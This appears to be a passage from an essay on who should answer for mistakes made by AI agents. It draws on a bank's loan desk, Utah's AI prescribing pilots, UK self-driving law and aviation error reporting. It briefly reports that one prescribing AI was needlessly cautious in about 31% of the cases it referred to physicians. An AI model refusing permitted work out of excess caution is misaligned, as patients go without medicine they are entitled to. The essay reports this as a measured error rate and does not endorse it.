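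Failing to report errors probably does more damage when AI agents make them than when human clerks do. A clerk who copies down the wrong judgment may never do it again, while an agent with a bad matching rule can repeat the mistake whenever it finds no exact match. If twenty officers each notice one false match a month and report them all, the bank receives twenty similar reports and somebody will probably check the rule. If they report only one in ten, the bank receives about two a month, and each may look like one officer's carelessness. The bank could also find the pattern without the officers' reports by searching the agents' logs for names that don't match, but somebody would first have to suspect a pattern.

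Patil and colleagues note that small changes in wording can make a request for an explanation sound like an accusation rather than friendly curiosity. A manager who says "help us understand why you signed this" may learn that the business name was missing from the summary, while one who says "justify your decision" is more likely to hear the officer defend her own conduct. Even an honest report helps only if someone who reads it is willing to change something. Robodebt, for example, ran for another two years after Colleen Taylor's letter.

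## Which arrangements match responsibility to control?

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether responsible governance "that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail". According to SmarterArticles, 72% of the 29 who answered agreed. The article about the panel gave companies two pieces of advice that are hard to follow together: to name a human accountable for every decision, and to "govern the system, not the agent", so that the developers, the company using the agent and the people who set its task share the responsibility.

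### Why naming a person is easier

The article argues for naming someone because regulators, courts and boards need a person to hold responsible and won't accept "the AI agent" as an answer. One panellist, the law professor Simon Chesterman, warned that firms and governments can shed responsibility more easily when everyone talks as if agents decide things. Some evidence supports him. In an experiment led by Emma Wiles, treating AI agents as employees shifted accountability away from people and lowered the quality of review, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*.

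Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, argued for looking at the whole system, telling the panel that people build agents, companies deploy them and someone profits. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* argues that searching for a single culprit no longer works, and proposes spreading ownership across teams. A few panellists rejected or qualified the original statement. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought companies could treat agents as autonomous decision makers when the stakes were low.

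The baker's bank could name the loan officer as the person responsible in an afternoon, by adding a field to a form. This would cost almost nothing, she could hardly refuse, and the bank would have something to show a regulator the next day. To govern the system, the bank would have to get the software supplier to open its logs, an engineer to change the matching rule, a manager to hire staff and the directors to read complaints, and each of them could say it was somebody else's job. A bank that sets out to do both will probably name the officer and then lose interest in governing the system.

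The two recommendations fit together better if the named person can change the system. At the baker's bank, that would be the manager who set the quota or the director who approved the agents.

### The power to stop, and time to look

If the bank keeps the officer's name on the letters, it could give her more control. *Responsibility Before Automation* argues that a person doesn't provide meaningful oversight just because the workflow stops at their screen, and asks what happens when that person says no. At present, if the officer refuses to sign a file, the agents apply the same matching rule to the next one. With the authority to stop an agent, she could suspend the rule for everybody's files until an engineer had looked at it.

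In Toyota's factories, a worker who sees a defect pulls a cord, a team leader comes over, and the line stops if they can't fix the problem quickly. Toyota also changed many other things about car production, so its success doesn't show how much the cord contributes. Pulling the cord is also easier when managers thank people for it. An officer who stops the agents and is criticized for the backlog at her annual review is less likely to stop them again.

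Authority to stop is of little use to someone who has no time to find a reason to stop. The United States limits the volume of one very similar kind of work, screening smear tests for cervical cancer. As with loan files, most slides are fine, hurried reading leaves no trace, and the person harmed may not find out for years. After newspapers reported that overworked laboratories were missing cancers, Congress passed a law in 1988 that led to a limit of 100 slides per technician in 24 hours. Laboratories must also recheck at least 10% of the tests that technicians call normal. The regulation forbids them to treat the maximum as a performance target, because a cap of 100 can easily become a requirement to read 100.

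The effects of limiting workloads have been measured better in nursing. In 2016 the Australian state of Queensland required many wards in 27 hospitals to have at least one nurse for every four patients by day and one for every seven at night. Matthew McHugh and colleagues (2021) compared these hospitals with 28 that had no such rule. After two years, a patient's odds of dying within 30 days had fallen by about 11% in the hospitals with the rule and hadn't fallen in the others. The researchers estimated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost. The study wasn't randomized, and nurses do far more than check a machine's work, so this is only indirect evidence for capping the number of files an officer signs.

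The employer pays for this option. At half an hour per file, sixty files take thirty hours, so the bank would need nearly four officers where it now has one. It might decide the agents were no longer worth having. Capping the files without hiring anyone would hurt applicants, since a baker with a failing oven can't wait three weeks for an answer.

This option could also leave the officer worse off. She deserves more of the blame for a mistake once she has the time to read a file and the power to stop it. But if that power exists only in a policy document, she is still a moral crumple zone, and the bank's policy makes blaming her look more justified.

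### Answering for a batch

Romanchuk and Bondar propose moving responsibility from individual decisions to batches or whole systems once decisions arrive faster than people can check them. The owner of a batch would answer for the rules, the error rate and the method of checking, and wouldn't have to pretend they had read each file.

Utah is trying something close to this in medicine. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that it will last a year and covers only treatments applied to the skin. Physician review has three stages, as Bruce (2026) describes in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*:

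| Patients | What a physician does | What the physician can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | The prescription itself |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | Further harm to that patient, and repeats |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Repeats of any mistake that the sample contains |

By the last stage the physician no longer appears to authorise each prescription, which is at least honest. The early stages should also expose common mistakes. Suppose the baker's bank had started this way, 2% of files contained a false match, and a proper review caught 80% of those matches. Reading the first 100 files properly would have given the bank about an 80% chance of catching at least one false match before the agents had refused thousands of people.

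Rare mistakes are harder to find. If one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients gets one. That may be acceptable for acne cream, but it wouldn't be for heart drugs.

Nolla's pilot is too new to have results, but an older one in Utah has some. Since January 2026, Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. In the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI sent the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them.

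Out of 100 requests, the AI recommended about two renewals that neither physician approved, and was needlessly cautious about nine. The company can now adjust the system to approve more. That may well help patients who would otherwise go without their medicine, but Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the requests, and the company benefits when the system needs them less. Utah has started an independent review. In an earlier update, about three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. A licensed practitioner was still authorising every request at that point, so the record is weak evidence of how safe the later stages will be.

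Somebody also has to decide when a system may move to lighter checks. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the state had told it late about the Doctronic agreement, and called for the state to suspend the pilot. The board oversees doctors' licences, so it was strange for the state to leave it out when it began reassigning doctors' work. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied to the board that it looked forward to involving it more in future, and the two have since set up a joint working group.

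The company pays for most of the checking at the start. Later, patients outside the sample bear more of the risk. The danger of batch ownership is that nobody answers for the baker's own file, and a manager could truthfully tell him that 98% of files were correct last month. To prevent this, the batch owner also has to handle complaints about individual files, and enough of them to notice when several have the same cause.

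### Moving the liability

Liability rules could also follow control more closely than they do now. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes unusually far in this direction. Under the Act, a car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge", and prosecutors can't charge that person with offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. The user-in-charge must still insure the car and keep it roadworthy, but the company behind the technology answers to a regulator for how it drives.

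The car may prompt the user-in-charge to take over, but it must allow enough time to respond, and the immunity lasts until that time runs out. Air France's pilots had no such period when their autopilot disconnected. An earlier law, from 2018, lets an injured person claim from the car's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how well it works. The Act also leaves a gap in criminal law. If a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, the user-in-charge is immune, and the company commits a crime only in narrower circumstances, such as hiding safety information from the regulator. The family might receive compensation and see the company fined, but no court would convict anyone of causing the death by bad driving.

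The loan officer wouldn't qualify for this kind of immunity, because monitoring the agents is her job. A bank that wanted to copy the Act would first have to show that its agents could refuse loans safely without her. If it couldn't, it would have to admit that her checks were essential and give her time to make them.

In 2026 a group at Harvard proposed sorting AI agents into classes, much as judges in medieval England did with animals such as dogs, foxes and wolves, according to SmarterArticles. Whoever controls the agent would then be liable. English courts traditionally made the keeper of a dangerous wild animal pay for the harm it did, however careful the keeper had been. The owner of a dog that bit someone usually had to pay only if he already knew the dog was vicious.

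Applied to banks, the rule for wolves might cover a new agent that can make payments, and the rule for dogs an agent with a narrow task and a long record. In both cases, the bank controls the agent and the officer doesn't. But the rule for dogs depends on what the bank knows, which gives the bank a reason to stay ignorant. Once twenty officers have reported false matches, the bank knows that its search agent makes these errors, so a badly run bank might prefer not to receive the reports. A rule that also covered what the bank should have known would reduce that temptation.

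Developers can accept liability voluntarily. The company behind IDx-DR, an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images, says it takes responsibility for the diagnosis and carries insurance for it. It can do this because the system performs one well-tested task. A supplier of general-purpose agents knows much less about what customers will ask them to do, so insurers would have trouble pricing the risk. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that several insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies.

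The best evidence on moving liability to employers comes from American states, which began in 1911 to make employers compensate injured workers without proof that the employer had been careless. James Chelius (1976) found that deaths from machinery fell under the new laws, but Price Fishback (1987) found that fatal accidents in coal mines rose. Fishback suggested that miners took more risks once they were sure of compensation, and mine owners couldn't easily watch miners who worked alone underground. A bank is more like a factory than a mine in this respect, because it can check whether an officer opened a court record. But if the bank promised never to hold false matches against her, she might well open fewer records.

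### Taking away the recommendation

A hospital can also change what the software does. In the white paper *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) tested how clinicians coped with different kinds of AI support. Twenty-one NHS doctors each saw three patients, played by actors, and had to decide whether to recommend insulin or a caesarean section. The researchers simulated the AI by writing its output in advance, and they made some of it conflict with clinical guidance or leave out an important part of the patient's situation.

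They compared six arrangements:

1. The doctor works without AI.
2. The AI gives a bare recommendation, which the doctor accepts or replaces.
3. The AI gives relevant information, such as the risks of each treatment, but no recommendation.
4. The AI gives both.
5. The AI talks to the patient and agrees on a decision, which the doctor signs off or rejects.
6. The AI talks to the patient first, and the doctor then sees the patient with a transcript and a recommendation to hand.

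The doctors generally preferred information without a recommendation, which saved them from looking up figures and left the choice to them. A bare recommendation made several uneasy, particularly when they disagreed with it. One kept wondering whether she was "barking up the wrong tree". Disagreeing was hard partly because the advice could be plausible without being best for the patient. Lawton and colleagues worry about "algorithmic deference", where clinicians follow advice against their own judgement to protect themselves from liability. This is worse than automation bias in one respect, because the clinician has noticed the problem.

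The fifth arrangement is closest to an agent workflow, since the AI does most of the work and the doctor signs. Every doctor who tried it called the patient in for a normal consultation instead, because they thought they would be liable either way. One said they would be free of responsibility only if the AI had done everything without their input. The arrangement therefore saved no time, though it should have saved the most. However, these doctors had no quota, and they might have signed if sixty patients had been waiting.

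The actors' answers are weak evidence that the AI's design affects blame. They said they would hold the doctor responsible for any harm after 91% of consultations in which the AI gave a bare recommendation, compared with 60% when it gave only information. But there were only about ten consultations of each kind, so a few different answers would have erased the gap.

The white paper recommends limiting AI to providing information until the United Kingdom reforms its product liability law. Until then, hospitals that want AI recommendations should consider buying them only if the supplier's contract shares the losses from harmful recommendations. Suppliers would lose some of the market for products that promise quick decisions, and clinicians would have to spend time interpreting the information they receive. Clinicians who receive too much information may ignore the AI or switch it off, as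 the white paper's title suggests. Two doctors complained about having to search the AI's conversation with the patient for the useful parts.

This option alone wouldn't have saved the baker. The officer received the false judgment as information and would have believed it with or without a recommendation underneath. Several of the doctors asked for sources beside the figures, and she needs sources too. If the summary showed the name on the judgment next to the name on the application, she could see the mismatch.

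### Reporting mistakes without fear

None of these arrangements will prevent every mistake, so organisations also need to hear about the mistakes that still happen. The airline industry learned this in 1974. A United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to an airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA flight hit the same mountain, and all 92 people on board died.

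The American aviation regulator set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots didn't trust it because the regulator could also punish them. NASA took over the scheme the next year. Its staff remove names from the reports, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. Similarly, bank officers should report false matches to someone who has no say in their pay or promotion.

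In 2001, Denmark's parliament passed a law that protected air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Mistakes themselves can't have increased that much, so most of these events must have gone unreported before. The numbers don't show how many accidents the reports prevented, which is a general weakness of research on reporting schemes.

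Hospitals have borrowed a related idea, "just culture", which the engineer and lawyer David Marx helped to popularise. Under it, managers should console someone who made a slip, coach someone who drifted into a risky habit, and punish only recklessness. Signing unread files would usually count as a risky habit. Since the quota encourages that habit, a fair manager would look at the quota before coaching the officer.

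Just culture has had mixed results. Mersey Care, an NHS trust in north-west England, began replacing disciplinary investigations with conversations about who had been hurt and what they needed. Kaur and colleagues (2019) estimated that the change benefited the trust by about £2.5 million, or 1% of its costs, partly because it suspended fewer staff. But they had no comparison group, and some of them were executives at the trust. In the United States, Marc Edwards found in 2018 that about four in five of the hospitals he surveyed had adopted just culture. Hospital staff across the country still rated their employers poorly on how they treated people who made mistakes, so many hospitals may have adopted just culture without changing much in practice.

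Peer support helps the person who made the mistake. At Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, trained colleagues answer calls from staff after a distressing event. Moran and colleagues (2020) estimated that the programme saved about $22,600 for each nurse who called, mainly because fewer nurses quit or took time off. The figure depends on estimates of what nurses would have done without the programme, and Albert Wu, who coined the term "second victim", was a founder of the programme and co-wrote the study. Peer support does not replace treatment for someone who has developed a moral injury.

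These schemes cost less than hiring three more officers, which is part of their appeal but also a risk. If every review of a mistake concludes that "the system" failed, and nobody has the job of changing the system, the bank treats its officer more kindly but still has an accountability sink, and the florist is still refused.

### Three ways to run the loan desk

The baker's bank could combine several of these ideas. Suppose 2% of the officer's sixty daily files contain a false match that leads to a refusal, and a full review catches 80% of these errors. She now reads sixteen randomly chosen files a day.

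Under a cap, the bank hires enough officers to read everything. Under batch ownership, the manager answers for the error rate and the matching rule, and the agents flag every file in which a name doesn't match exactly. Suppose that they flag six files a day, and that these contain 80% of the false matches. The officer reads those six and ten others chosen at random. In a month of twenty working days, the results would be:

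| | Officers | False refusals sent out | Who answers to the baker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | About 19 | The officer, who can reopen one file |
| Cap on files | Nearly 4 | About 5 | The officer, who had time to read the file |
| Batch ownership | 1 | About 8 | The manager, who can change the rule |

Batch ownership gets most of the benefit of the cap without the extra staff, but only for the kind of mistake the bank already knows about. If an agent invented a judgment under the baker's exact name, nothing would flag it. An officer would have an 80% chance of catching it under the cap but only about 15% under batch ownership, slightly worse than the 21% she has now, because she would spend part of her day on flagged files. The bank could start with the cap for a few months, as Utah does with its first patients, and move to batches once it knew what the agents tended to get wrong.

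The officer should also be able to suspend the closest-match rule when she finds a second false match in a week. That would delay about six files a day until an engineer responded. Most applicants could tolerate the delay, but one whose oven is failing might not, so the bank could let the officer handle urgent files by hand.

As a third measure, the bank could promise to compensate people it wrongly refuses, up to some limit, and not to discipline officers for mistakes they couldn't have seen from their summaries. This would give the bank a financial reason to reduce false refusals and the officer less reason to keep quiet when she finds one, though it wouldn't stop any of the eight false refusals on the first day. The protection shouldn't cover an officer who skips the flagged files, since she now has time to review them.

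A promise of compensation does little for applicants who don't know they have a claim. The refusal letter would have to name the judgment, the court and the debtor, and give the phone number of someone who can correct the record. Some applicants would use these details to dispute debts they really owe, and the manager would need staff to handle the disputes. But the baker could see in seconds that the debtor was a different firm.
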